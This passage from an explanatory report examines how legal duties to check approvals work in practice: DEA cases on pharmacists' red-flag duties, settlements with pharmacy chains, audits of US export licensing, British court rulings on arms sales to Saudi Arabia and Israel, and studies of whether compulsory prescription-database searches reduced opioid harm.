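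Each side called a pharmacist as an expert. DiGi Graham, for the government, testified that to resolve a red flag, a pharmacist must speak to the prescriber or the patient and then record the resolution on the prescription, in the computer or in a logbook. "If it's not documented, it wasn't done," she said. Julie Akers, for the pharmacy, agreed that Louisiana's professional standard required documentation, but said a pharmacist could resolve a red flag by reading the patient's file. In her view, the file itself could serve as the record if it "tells a clinically appropriate story", and the pharmacist did not have to note having read it.

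Akers's own evidence on C.E. showed the weakness of this. She inferred from his file that the prescriber was very probably a neurosurgeon, which would have made the opioid unsurprising. But most of the prescriptions at issue for C.E. came from Neumann's father, and Neumann had never claimed to have reasoned as Akers did. An expert can make a reasonable case for an approval afterwards without learning anything about why the approver gave it.

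Graham's maxim isn't literally true either, because a busy pharmacist can phone a doctor and forget to write it down. The DEA used it as a rule of evidence. It refused to credit unwritten explanations given after the event, reasoning that it could hardly enforce the law if each case depended on how plausible they sounded. It also inferred from the missing notes that Neumann had never resolved the red flags. But a missing record is weak evidence until investigators have looked everywhere it could be, as the DEA had accepted in an earlier case against Superior Pharmacy. Investigators there had produced only the prescriptions, without the patient profiles, and had not asked where else the pharmacists might have kept notes.

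The DEA held that it did not have to prove that any prescription was illegitimate or that anyone had been harmed. Failing to resolve and document the red flags was enough. This made corresponding responsibility a duty to follow a process, much like Money3's duties to inquire and verify, which it broke.

### The appeal court's narrower duty

The order lasted just over a year, until the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, set it aside on 13 February 2026. Willett (2026), in *Neumann’s Pharmacy, L.L.C., versus Drug Enforcement Administration*, held for the court that a pharmacist breaks the rule only if she fills a prescription that was invalid when the doctor issued it and knows that it was invalid. The DEA had never determined whether the doctor's prescriptions were invalid. It had also applied the wrong test by asking whether the pharmacist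 knew "or had reason to know" that they were.

His reasoning was partly grammatical. We assume that someone who knowingly fills an invalid prescription knows it is invalid, just as we assume that a child who knowingly takes his sibling's toy knows whose toy it is. He added that breaking the rule can be a felony, and that courts normally require knowledge of every element of a crime. The DEA's second ground was that falling below Louisiana's professional standard took Neumann outside "the usual course" of practice. He rejected it for a similar reason, because that reading would turn every negligent mistake into a federal crime.

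Within the Fifth Circuit, the process duty is now closer to an outcome duty, and it applies only to people who act knowingly. Hull and Palmer (2026), in *Surprise! Fifth Circuit Rejects DEA's Longstanding Interpretation of a Pharmacist's "Corresponding Responsibility"*, expect the DEA to find this a heavy burden and note that the Sixth Circuit accepted the "reason to know" test in 2008. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held in 2020 that a pharmacy fails in its responsibility if it fills prescriptions without taking and documenting steps to resolve red flags. A pharmacy with no such documentation could therefore lose its registration in Florida but be much harder to punish in Texas. The DEA still brings cases. In August, Forsyth County News' *Inside the DEA's case against Goodson Drug* (2026) reported that the agency had moved to suspend a pharmacy in Georgia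 over years of suspicious prescription patterns, without speaking to any employees.

A rule that punishes approvers only for what they know gives them a reason not to check. A pharmacist who calls the doctor and gets an evasive answer now knows something that could convict her, and that she wouldn't have known without calling. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this by treating a person as knowing a fact if she believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The court in Willett left open whether that would be enough under this regulation. The doctrine would not cover a pharmacist who was in a hurry and never thought about the question. But checking can also protect a pharmacist. The court cited its own 1979 statement that a doctor's confirmation is evidence that the pharmacist did not know, though not a guarantee.

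The DEA and the court even disagreed about whether Neumann's ignorance of state law counted against her. She had not known that Louisiana bars doctors from prescribing controlled drugs to their own children. The DEA treated this as an aggravating factor, while Willett treated it as a reason she could not have broken the federal rule by filling the prescriptions her father wrote for her.

Willett sent the case back without finding that she had behaved well. The DEA may yet revoke the registration on other grounds, because the revocation statute does not itself require knowledge. The DEA could also add a duty to check and document to its regulations, since Willett accepted that it "may pursue stricter standards through lawful means". Six months later, the regulations still contained no such duty.

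### When the employer controls the check

All of this assumes that the pharmacist is free to investigate and has enough time and information to do so. Graham once lacked that freedom. She testified that early in her career the owner of an Oklahoma pharmacy asked her to do things she knew were wrong, and that she complied because she feared losing her job. The state's pharmacy board suspended her for two years.

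In January 2025 the Justice Department made a similar complaint on a far larger scale when it sued Walgreens, which then had more than 8,000 pharmacies. It alleged that since August 2012 the company had knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions, including trinities and early refills of opioids, and had pressed pharmacists to work so fast that they could not confirm whether each prescription was valid. According to the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*, it also alleged that Walgreens refused to share its internal data on prescribers with its pharmacists and stopped them from warning one another about problematic prescribers. The case ended in a settlement, as did an earlier federal case against Walmart, so no court has decided whether the allegations were true.

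If that is true, even careful pharmacists could not have made some of the checks. Suppose a doctor sends 2,000 near-identical opioid prescriptions to 200 shops. Each shop receives ten, too few to seem unusual, and only head office can see all 2,000. A pharmacist without those figures may approve in good faith while her employer holds the evidence that she should refuse. The same could happen with a program that renews prescriptions, like the Utah one described in a later section, if its operator gave it the patient's file but no information about the prescriber.

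Walgreens agreed in April 2025 to pay $300 million, and another $50 million if it is sold, merged or transferred before the 2032 fiscal year. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that it strongly disagreed with the government's legal theory and admitted no liability. If "millions" of prescriptions means at least two million, even the full $350 million is at most $175 per prescription, far below the maximum civil penalty of $80,850. But the government based the amount on what Walgreens could afford, so it is weak evidence of how strong the case was.

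The conditions attached to the payment may matter more than the money. For seven years Walgreens must require its pharmacists to confirm that prescriptions are valid, train them annually, block prescribers it knows to be writing illegitimate prescriptions, and verify that each pharmacy has enough staff to comply. The staffing requirement matters because telling pharmacists to check prescriptions does little good if they have no time to do it.

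DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026) describes a complaint first filed in 2020 and settled on 28 August 2026. The government alleged that Walmart pharmacists had reported suspect prescribers to the compliance team at head office, partly through thousands of "refusal-to-fill" forms. The team allegedly knew that some of these prescribers ran pill mills, and the company's pharmacies filled their prescriptions anyway. One compliance director wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was "a far better use" of managers' time than analysing the forms.

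No court has tested what that email meant in context. Taken at face value, it describes a company that collected good evidence and did not act on it. Refusing a prescription at one pharmacy does little if the customer can take it to another branch where the pharmacist knows nothing about the doctor. Walmart must now monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns, set up a process for evaluating suspect prescribers, and run a hotline for staff and patients.

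Other companies have settled too. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes agreements with the chain Rite Aid and the mail-order pharmacy OptumRx. Rite Aid's was worth nearly $410 million on paper, but most of that was a claim in its bankruptcy. OptumRx paid $20 million over trinity prescriptions. In October, Bureaucracy Times' *The Doctors, the Drugstores, and the Warnings* (2026) reported that CVS would pay $315 million. Settlements like these give pharmacists little idea of how much checking a court would consider enough.

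### Patients refused at the counter

Pharmacists who are unsure when a warning sign requires them to refuse a prescription may turn away people who need the drug. In Accurate Clinic's *Letter to pharmacist regarding 50 mile policies* (2026), a Louisiana pain doctor describes one of the clinic's patients, who lives in Baton Rouge. A CVS there refused her prescription because the clinic was more than 50 miles away. A CVS near the clinic then refused it because she lived more than 50 miles from the pharmacy. The doctor adds that many of the clinic's patients have no insurance and can't use mail-order pharmacies instead.

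This is one story, from a doctor whose practice depends on pharmacies filling its prescriptions, and it can't show how often such things happen. Walmart's refusal forms suggest that pharmacists turn away many people, but a form records a suspicion, not whether the patient was in pain. The story does show how a fixed rule can go wrong. Distance is a reasonable red flag because people may travel a long way to buy drugs from pill mills, but uninsured patients with chronic pain also travel far because few doctors will treat them.

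Cash raises the same problem. Graham counted any payment without insurance as a red flag, including payment by card, and the judge at the hearing agreed that this applied even to patients who had no insurance. Neumann's lawyers argued that it should count only when a patient has insurance and avoids using it. S.W. lived in the United Kingdom and, according to Neumann, had no American insurance. The DEA did not decide the point in her case.

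The penalties can push a pharmacy toward refusing prescriptions or toward filling them, depending on how often it expects to be caught. Suppose it earns $10 on a prescription and expects to pay the full $80,850 whenever it fills an invalid one. By the formula in the first section, it does best to refuse whenever the chance of invalidity is above about 1 in 8,000, which would exclude many honest patients. If it expects to be caught only once for every 1,000 invalid prescriptions it fills, the expected penalty falls to about $81 and the threshold rises to about 11%. Neither threshold accounts for the patient's pain or the harm of an overdose.

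Pharmacists also object that the DEA has not spelled out the rules. The American Pharmacists Association's *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of red flags* says that "red flags" appears in no DEA regulation. It calls the duty to document "standardless" because the DEA has not explained who must write the note, where, in how much detail, or how long to keep it. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the DEA has said that no categorical list is possible because what counts as a red flag depends on circumstances, which can include local news.

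The DEA answered this complaint in the Neumann order. It said that the detailed decisions it regularly publishes against pharmacies give ample notice, and that Neumann had breached basic, clear principles. This answer is persuasive on drug combinations, because both experts and Neumann herself accepted that combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine was a red flag, and Louisiana's rules require pharmacists to look for drug interactions and duplicated treatments. It is weaker on cash payments, where the two sides disagreed about what the red flag was, and on documentation, where the two experts disagreed.

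A published list of red flags would help give pharmacists notice, but it would also show forgers what to avoid and might encourage more rules like the 50-mile one. The DEA's position is that a red flag calls for an inquiry. A pharmacy that refuses everyone from beyond a certain distance skips that inquiry, as does one that fills every prescription, but the regulation penalizes only filling.

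## Export licensing: audits and court review of approvals

Lenders and pharmacies answer to a regulator for what they approve, but when a government department decides whether machines or missiles can be exported, auditors, other departments and judges have to check its work. The best evidence comes from auditors in the United States and from the courts in Britain.

### How the United States decides

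Suppose an American company wants to sell a vibration-testing machine to an engineering institute abroad. The machine can test parts for cars or missiles, so it is a "dual-use" item, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce. *Part 750*, BIS's licensing rules as of March 2026, sets out what happens next.

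BIS considers the item, its stated use, the reliability of every party to the sale and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, it either handles the case itself or refers it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A condition might bar the institute from sharing the machine's technology with people from certain countries.

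If the departments disagree, the application goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce appointee, decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. An application should be settled or referred to the President within 90 days, not counting pauses for steps such as an overseas check on the buyer.

A licence normally lasts four years and covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. The exporter must pass on any conditions in writing and keep the licence, the supporting documents and the shipping records.

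Export licensing rules, like American credit law, require more explanation for a denial than for an approval. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. The rules don't require this of a department that recommends approval, and they treat a department that misses the 30-day deadline as having no objection. If BIS intends to deny an application, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and what changes might lead to approval.

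At least a couple of doubtful exports have been approved because a reviewer missed the deadline. *Export Controls* (2025), a February report on firearms by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a State Department bureau that did not know how long it had to respond. An official there recalled a couple of applications that the bureau would have recommended denying, but it answered too late. State sent its recommendations without the bureau's view, and Commerce approved the licences.

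Other applications never reached State. A department can tell Commerce to stop sending it certain kinds of application, and in 2020 State's nonproliferation bureau did this for some firearms exports to 47 countries. Such exemptions can be sensible because they save reviewers' time for riskier cases. But by 2023 seven of the 47 countries were on the State human rights bureau's list of places needing extra review. Officials GAO interviewed in the reviewing bureaus did not know the exemptions existed. State also had no department-wide guidance on recording the reasons for a recommendation. A licence file with no objection from State is therefore weak evidence that anyone there with the relevant knowledge read the application.

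### Seventy-six approved files

The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audited a random sample of approved applications for exports to China and reported the results in *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (Scott, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 17,801 such applications in the five fiscal years to September 2022. The auditors took 76 of them, interviewed the officer responsible for each, and tested eight checks that the officer should have made.

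| What the officer had to check | How the auditors tested it |
|---|---|
| The application is complete | Looked for the item's description, classification, use, quantity and price |
| Names and addresses are valid | Looked for the code that BIS's enforcement staff give to each validated party |
| The item has the right classification | Compared its description with the official control list |
| The stated use is plausible | Compared it with how industry generally uses the item |
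| The recipient may have the item | Searched the government's list of restricted parties |
| Enforcement staff's advice | Compared it with the officer's recommendation |
| Other departments' review | Confirmed that the officer had referred the application to the right ones |
| A senior officer's approval | Confirmed that a senior officer had reviewed the file |

They found no approval that broke the regulations. Scott judged the process adequate for reducing the risk of inappropriate approvals, and credited the audit trail and the practice of making named people responsible for each decision. The DEA could not have run the same test on Neumann's pharmacy, because the explanations for many approvals existed only in the owner's memory.

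Scott gives the margin of error as plus or minus zero, which is too generous. If 1% of the 17,801 approvals had been faulty, or about 178 licences, a random sample of 76 would still have had a 47% chance of containing none of them. At 4%, or about 712 licences, the chance drops to 4.5%. So, treating it as a simple random sample, the audit makes an error rate above 4% unlikely but says little about rates below that. To rule out a 1% rate with similar confidence, the auditors would have needed about 300 clean files. (Their actual sample was slightly more complicated, because they deliberately took extra files from some groups and then adjusted for it.)

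A larger sample would not have improved the checks. The audit concerned China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and military industry, under which a truthful civilian buyer may still pass the technology on to the military. A front company with a plausible purpose, a validated address and no entry on the restricted list could pass every test in the table. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that officers followed the procedure than that the procedure kept technology from China's military.

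Someone has to check in person to learn where exported goods went. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its June report on licensing, counted 1,509 checks on foreign recipients in 2023, some before a licence was issued and some after shipment. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year, or about 25 for every check. Also in 2023, an assassin killed a presidential candidate in Ecuador with an American gun that had been exported legally to Peru under a Commerce licence. However carefully an auditor read the licence application, it could not have shown that the gun would be used in that killing.

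The sample also left out refusals. BIS processed 24,048 applications for China over the five years, so roughly 6,000 were denied or returned to the applicant without a decision. Some of those applicants may have lost harmless sales, but a sample of approvals can't show how many.

Such a sample also excludes what people may do without a licence. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a licence to give Chinese nationals working in the United States access to certain advanced chip technology. BIS and the other departments had decided that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk, and most public comments supported that view. Scott did not dispute the decision, but pointed out that BIS relied on companies' internal controls and had no programme to test whether they worked. BIS eventually agreed to his recommendation that it act to reduce the risk.

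### What the reviewing departments could see

The inspector general confirmed that officers had referred applications to the right departments. He did not test whether those departments had the information they needed, and GAO's June report suggests that they often had trouble getting it.

BIS processes applications on one computer system and sends them to the other departments on another. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a third, a classified website that only a few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials told GAO that they didn't always know whether such a report existed. The Walgreens pharmacists may have had a similar problem, since the Justice Department alleged that head office kept its data on suspicious doctors from them.

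Officials sometimes recommended denying an application only because a disagreement would start the dispute process, in which all the departments receive more information. They admitted that this was slow and wasteful. It also means that a recorded objection did not always reflect a real concern about the export, so anyone studying these files to learn which exports experts thought dangerous would be misled.

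GAO also found that conditions could be removed from licences after the departments had agreed on them. Defense identified seven licences from which it said BIS had removed conditions settled in the dispute process. Nobody had consulted Defense, and its officials discovered the changes later, while looking up old licences as precedents for new applications.

BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licences, following its own 2014 memorandum on standard licence terms. In three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned items or uses outside the transaction. BIS said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the other two. Defense answered that the memorandum did not allow BIS to act alone.

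If BIS is right about the five, the deletions may have done no harm. Defense chose the examples, so they don't show how common the practice was. But Defense had agreed to one set of terms and the exporter received another, which defeats the purpose of a second approver even when the deleted conditions are redundant. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the dispute process instead of deleting conditions. GAO was not convinced that this would help, because all seven licences had already been through that process. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions and help them get access to all relevant information.

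### Britain's "clear risk" test

British ministers decide on arms exports under published criteria. Criterion 2c forbids a licence if there is a "clear risk" that someone might use the items in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight. Under the guidance, officials should consider the buyer's past record, stated intentions and capacity to obey the law. Isolated violations need not block a sale, but a pattern of them should cause serious concern.

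As written, this is an outcome duty, like the Australian ban on unsuitable loans. But British judges reviewing a minister's decision ask whether the minister reached it lawfully and rationally, not whether they would have decided the same way, so much of the argument in court is about process.

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen at the request of Yemen's president. That December, British ministers decided to keep licensing arms the Saudis might use there. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, challenged the decision. It lost in the High Court in 2017 but won on one point in the Court of Appeal in June 2019.

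The Ministry of Defence kept alleged violations in a database called the Tracker. According to the full judgment, available from The National Archives, each entry in an early version had a box labelled "IHL breach?", meaning a breach of international humanitarian law. Nobody ever filled in the box, and officials later removed it. The government had no document explaining why it had decided not to assess whether the alleged violations were breaches.

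The government had a serious defence. An exporting state is not a court, and it seldom knows what a foreign commander knew when he chose a target. Criterion 2c concerns future risk, and officials had plenty of evidence about that from following reports of incidents, training Saudi forces and obtaining assurances from Saudi leaders. The judges accepted that this work was thorough and that ministers deserved considerable respect on such matters.

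But the judges held that it was irrational not even to try to work out whether past strikes had broken the law. If violations were continuing despite the training and the assurances, neither was strong evidence of future conduct. The government's position was also awkward, because it claimed to understand the strikes better than the United Nations and human rights groups did, yet argued that it should not have to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

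The Court of Appeal's *R CAAT v SSIT Press Summary* (2019) explains that the ruling required ministers to reconsider the licences but not to suspend them. CAAT had not requested a suspension. Ministers also did not have to reach a conclusion about every incident. The trade secretary promised the court that he would grant no new licences in the meantime for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen. Three months later his successor, Liz Truss, had to tell Parliament about two breaches of that promise (Truss, *Arms and Military Equipment Exports to Saudi Arabia*, 2019).

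### The same answer, with reasons

The government then carried out the missing assessment. *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT* (Popplewell and Henshaw, 2023), a High Court judgment on CAAT's second challenge, describes the method. By October 2019 the Tracker contained 486 incidents. A three-person panel examined each one. Its members were a ministry lawyer, an airman with experience of air-dropped weapons and someone who knew the fighting in Yemen. They set aside allegations that were not credible and sorted the rest into possible breaches, unlikely breaches, and cases with too little information to tell. Officials then treated every possible breach as if it were proven, and set out their reasoning in a 47-page paper with long annexes.

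The government reached the same decision as before. Truss (2020), in *Trade Update*, told Parliament that the possible breaches were "isolated incidents" that had happened at different times and for different reasons. She concluded that there was no clear risk, because Saudi Arabia genuinely intended to obey the law and was able to. Licensing then resumed. Amnesty International UK called the violations widespread and systematic, and accused the government of trying to get around the problem.

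CAAT went back to court and lost in June 2023. It argued, among other things, that British officials should have asked the Saudis for more details about strikes they had too little information to assess. The government admitted in its own paper that it was difficult, if not impossible, to assess a strike reliably unless the coalition's investigators had looked into it, so whether a strike counted against Saudi Arabia could depend on whether the coalition had investigated itself. The judges replied that asking about every unresolved case would have been a huge undertaking and would have harmed diplomatic relations, and that ministers could reasonably decide it was not worth doing. They added that officials had also searched these cases for patterns.

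A deeper disagreement was about what "clear risk" means. If an air force carries out 20,000 strikes and each has only a 0.02% chance of being a serious violation, the chance of at least one violation in the whole campaign is about 98%. In the earlier case, CAAT had argued that a clear risk of one more bombed hospital would be enough to stop sales. In 2023 a lawyer for Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, argued that if the number of breaches was normal for such a war, as the government's paper suggested, more were bound to follow.

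Popplewell and Henshaw asked instead whether past breaches revealed a systemic weakness that nobody had fixed. They were reassured that possible breaches were few compared with the number of strikes. Under this approach, a country that flies more missions can commit more violations before they count against it. But CAAT's reading would rule out sales to almost any country fighting a long air war, including one defending itself, because no air force avoids every unlawful mistake.

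The judges put the number and details of the possible breaches in a secret judgment, so outsiders can't check how few there were. The public also doesn't know how officials classified the August 2018 strike on a bus in a busy market at Dhayan, which reportedly killed about 43 people. The coalition's own investigators found that the order to attack had not followed the rules for protecting civilians, and that an order to abort had not reached the pilot in time. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates did see the secret evidence and argued against the government in CAAT's interest. According to the judges, the lead special advocate did not criticise the part of the paper that looked for patterns.

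### When ministers find a clear risk and approve anyway

In the Saudi case, ministers continued exports because they found no clear risk. In September 2024, in a case concerning Israel's war in Gaza, they allowed some exports even though they had found a clear risk. *Al-Haq v Secretary Of State for Business and Trade* (Dingemans, 2025) describes that decision and the litigation that followed.

The foreign secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law, and that the clear-risk threshold was met for items its forces might use in Gaza. The business secretary suspended the licences for those items, but still allowed British companies to supply parts for the F-35, a combat aircraft that Israel flies, to the international programme that builds and maintains it.

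Eight partner countries run that programme, and customers such as Israel draw on the same pool of spare parts. The defence secretary advised that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel alone without disrupting the whole programme. He warned that even a brief disruption would have a profound effect on international peace and security and would weaken American confidence in Britain and NATO. In effect, he argued that refusal would do more harm than approval, and that much of the harm would fall on allies who had done nothing wrong.

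Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exception broke Britain's obligations under the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Genocide Convention. It also objected that ministers had decided the F-35 programme outweighed the risk in Gaza without first trying to measure how serious that risk was.

In June 2025 the High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring the case. It held that ministers had not misapplied their criteria, because they had openly decided not to apply them. The criteria allow for specific measures announced to Parliament, and ministers had announced this one. The court also held that the treaties were not part of domestic law, that decisions about defence and foreign relations belonged to ministers, and that ministers had reasoned carefully. In November the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Dingemans treated the High Court's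 finding that the business secretary had departed from the criteria as decisive. He also accepted that ministers could rationally conclude that no level of risk would have outweighed the need to keep supplying the programme.

That last step seems to conflict with the 2019 ruling, which required ministers to assess past violations even though doing so was difficult. The difference follows from the arithmetic in the first section, which shows that a check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. The Saudi decision depended on whether there was a clear risk, so evidence about past strikes could have changed it. Ministers had already accepted the risk in Gaza, so measuring it more precisely would have been pointless if nothing they learned about its size could have changed their decision.

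Al-Haq's best reply is that this makes the premise very important, and no court had fully tested it. If some interest outweighs any risk to civilians, however large, a "clear risk" test offers no protection where that interest applies. A judge had earlier refused to let Al-Haq challenge how the government assessed Israel's conduct, and Al-Haq had not appealed. The government can reply that ministers gave their reasons in public, that Parliament could hold them to account, and that judges are badly placed to weigh the cohesion of a military alliance against deaths in a foreign war.

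The documents in Al-Haq's case were far better than those in CAAT's first case. They showed what ministers believed about the risk, which rule they set aside, and why. In CAAT's case, the judges in 2019 could fault the missing assessment without saying what it should have concluded. Al-Haq needed the court to rule on the ministers' reasons, and the court held that this was a job for ministers. A record makes it possible to review an approval, but a court may still decide that the review is not its role.

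## Natural experiments: what required checks did to harm and to access

Economists estimate whether a required check prevents harm by comparing places or products that became subject to it with similar ones that did not. They need the comparison because nobody can observe what the same approver would have done without the check. A court or an auditor can establish whether an approver followed a rule, but not whether the rule prevents harm.

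Suppose 30% of emergency patients in one state leave with an opioid prescription. The state then requires doctors to search a database before prescribing, and the share falls to 24%. Over the same period, it falls from 28% to 26% in neighbouring states without the rule. Prescribing was evidently falling anyway, so a researcher would credit the rule only with the extra drop of four percentage points (six minus two). This design, called difference-in-differences, works only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand and whether the rule appears to have changed outcomes it shouldn't affect.

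A four-point fall isn't automatically good news. Some of the missing prescriptions would have been false approvals, and others would have treated severe pain. It helps to know why the number fell, and there are three main possibilities:

- **Information.** The doctor learns that the patient collected the same pills elsewhere last week, and refuses. Approvals should fall for people with worrying records and hardly at all for anyone else.
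- **Friction.** Searching takes time, so the doctor stops approving borderline requests and never runs the search. This affects people with clean records too.
- **Fear of liability.** An approver who may have to defend a decision later avoids a whole category of requests. Approvals fall where the legal exposure is greatest, which may not be where the harm is.

### Voluntary and compulsory searches

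Nearly every American state has a prescription monitoring database, which pharmacists can search when they see a red flag. At first, most states didn't require doctors to use it, and few did. A year after Florida's database opened, fewer than one in ten of the state's physicians had created a login. When New York made searches compulsory in 2013, they rose from under 400 a day to more than 40,000.

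*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) compared the two kinds of law using claims from 2007 to 2013 for a random 5% of people in Medicare's drug programme, which covers older and disabled Americans. It found no reduction in misuse in the seventeen states that introduced a database in that period without requiring doctors to use it. Results were clearer in the ten states that made searches compulsory in at least some circumstances.

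| Measure, among patients taking opioids | Change after searches became compulsory |
|---|---|
| Prescriptions from five or more prescribers in six months | Down 8% |
| Prescriptions filled at five or more pharmacies in six months | Down 16% |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | Down 6% |
| More than seven months' supply in six months | Down 5% (weaker evidence) |
| Average daily dose above the equivalent of 120 mg of morphine | No change |
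| Opioid poisonings | No statistically significant change |

The largest falls were in visits to several prescribers or pharmacies, which a doctor can see only through the database. This is consistent with the checks working by giving doctors information. Use of statins and antidepressants, which the laws did not target, did not change significantly. Cancer patients did not lose access to large quantities of opioids and, if anything, became more likely to receive them, perhaps because doctors felt safer prescribing once they had ruled out misuse.

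Some patients seem to have avoided the check by going to prescribers in other states. After a state made searches compulsory, its residents got more of their opioids out of state, although the evidence for this is weaker. The states' databases were barely connected at the time, so a doctor across the border saw nothing suspicious.

The wording of the laws mattered too. Three of the ten states required a database search only when the doctor was already suspicious, while five required one from almost everybody. The broad laws appeared to reduce excessive quantities more, though the differences were not always statistically significant. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that, among working-age patients with commercial insurance, only the broadest mandates reduced prescribing after emergency visits. These results complicate the case for targeting checks at red flags, because targeting works when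 the approver can see the warning sign before checking, and here the sign was often in the database itself.

### Did doctors learn something, or just avoid the bother?

Kentucky required prescribers to search the database from July 2012, and the share registered with it soon rose from about a third to 95%. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) compares the state with 34 others that had no mandate, using a large commercial insurer's records of emergency visits. Emergency departments suit the question because patients can't choose their doctor and the doctor rarely knows them. The mandate cut the share of visits followed by an opioid prescription by 2.3 percentage points, or about 9%.

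To separate the effect of the database's information from the effect of the burden of checking it, they divided patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. For patients who had not, the database contained nothing that should make a doctor refuse, yet prescriptions still fell by 1.5 points. Prescriptions fell by 3.5 points among patients with a recent prescription, and by nearly 9 among those who had used three or more prescribers or pharmacies.

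Alpert and colleagues assumed that hassle affected patients with and without recent prescriptions equally, so they attributed any extra fall among recent users to information. They estimated this extra fall at 1.9 points. Recent users made 38% of the visits, so information accounts for 0.38 × 1.9, or about 0.7 points, of the total 2.3-point fall. That is 31%, and they attributed the other 69% to hassle. When they weighted the results by diagnosis instead, the split was about even.

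The required search reduced prescribing mainly for patients who were less likely to need opioids. For patients with fractures or kidney stones, who often need an opioid, prescribing started at 64% and did not fall significantly. For back pain, headaches and sprains, where guidelines generally advise against opioids, it fell by 6 percentage points from 38%. Doctors apparently spent the few minutes a search required when the patient clearly needed the drug, and otherwise often suggested something else.

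The 69% is a remainder that includes every effect of the mandate except that of information. Some of it could be fear, if the mandate reminded doctors that the authorities could see what they prescribed. Alpert and colleagues expected this effect to be small because the database had existed for years. But patients with no recent opioid use who still got a prescription received about 5% fewer days' supply. Their doctors had already searched the database by then, so the effort of searching can't directly explain the smaller supply. Either these patients had different needs from those who got opioids before the mandate, or their doctors had become more cautious.

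The estimate also rests on a single state. Prescribing in Kentucky was already falling faster than elsewhere, and allowing for that trend cuts the basic estimate from 5.2 points to 2.7. The same law also tightened the rules for pain clinics. The overall fall could be due to chance under the most demanding statistical test, which repeats the analysis for each of the other 34 states as if that state had passed the mandate.

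Later mandates did less, at least in surgery. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 600,000 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or over. In the 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 and 2018, it found no significant change in how often surgeons prescribed opioids, how much they prescribed, or how many patients suffered an adverse event within 30 days. This is compatible with the Kentucky results. A surgeon whose patient is in obvious pain will do the search and prescribe anyway. Surgeons often prescribe more pills than patients need, but a search takes as long for 50 pills as for ten, so it gives them no reason to prescribe fewer.

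### Overdoses and untreated pain

Fewer prescriptions do not necessarily mean less harm, because people who are refused may turn to the illegal market. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, found that the databases led doctors to prescribe opioids to fewer patients. Some long-term users then went to prescribers in other states or switched to heroin, and the rise in heroin overdoses offset the fall in hospitalisations and deaths from prescription opioids. (Their finding that the databases themselves reduced prescribing sits awkwardly with Buchmueller and Carey's result for voluntary ones.)

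*Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025) studied deaths in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020. Compulsory searches were associated with 15% more opioid overdose deaths overall, and 32% more among Hispanic people. Deaths from prescription-type opioids such as oxycodone did not change significantly overall, but rose among Black and Hispanic people.

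The mandates may not have caused all these deaths. The number of states with mandates grew from two to 36 while illegal fentanyl was spreading, and states where deaths were already rising may have been more likely to adopt them. The study's model also associates laws that widen access to naloxone, an overdose antidote, with 5% more overdose deaths. The antidote probably didn't cause that increase, which suggests that the model may not fully separate the effects of laws from these other factors. Earlier research is inconclusive. *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids* reports that, of eight studies of opioid deaths, half found a fall and the rest found a rise or no change.

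Laws aimed at the worst approvers have a somewhat better record. Many states regulate pain clinics directly because a few clinics write a disproportionate share of opioid prescriptions. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* estimates that these laws prevented about 0.9 opioid deaths per 100,000 people, though this result is only weakly significant. It finds no significant change in deaths from illicit opioids. Joshi and colleagues found that pain-clinic laws with criminal penalties were associated with 15% fewer overdose deaths. Their model's difficulty with naloxone laws is a reason to be cautious about this estimate too.

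False refusals are harder to count, since insurance claims don't record pain. In Kentucky, prescriptions for other painkillers rose by 0.7 points, much less than the drop in opioid prescriptions, although many patients may have bought something over the counter. Patients did not return to emergency departments more often in the following year, which is mildly reassuring, but a person can be in pain at home for months without generating a claim. The review *Opioid deprescribing* cites research in which monitoring strained patients' trust in their doctors and left pain undertreated. *When regulation disrupts treatment* recommends asking patients directly about delayed and interrupted treatment, because prescribing databases may not show it.

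### Mortgages and the ability to repay

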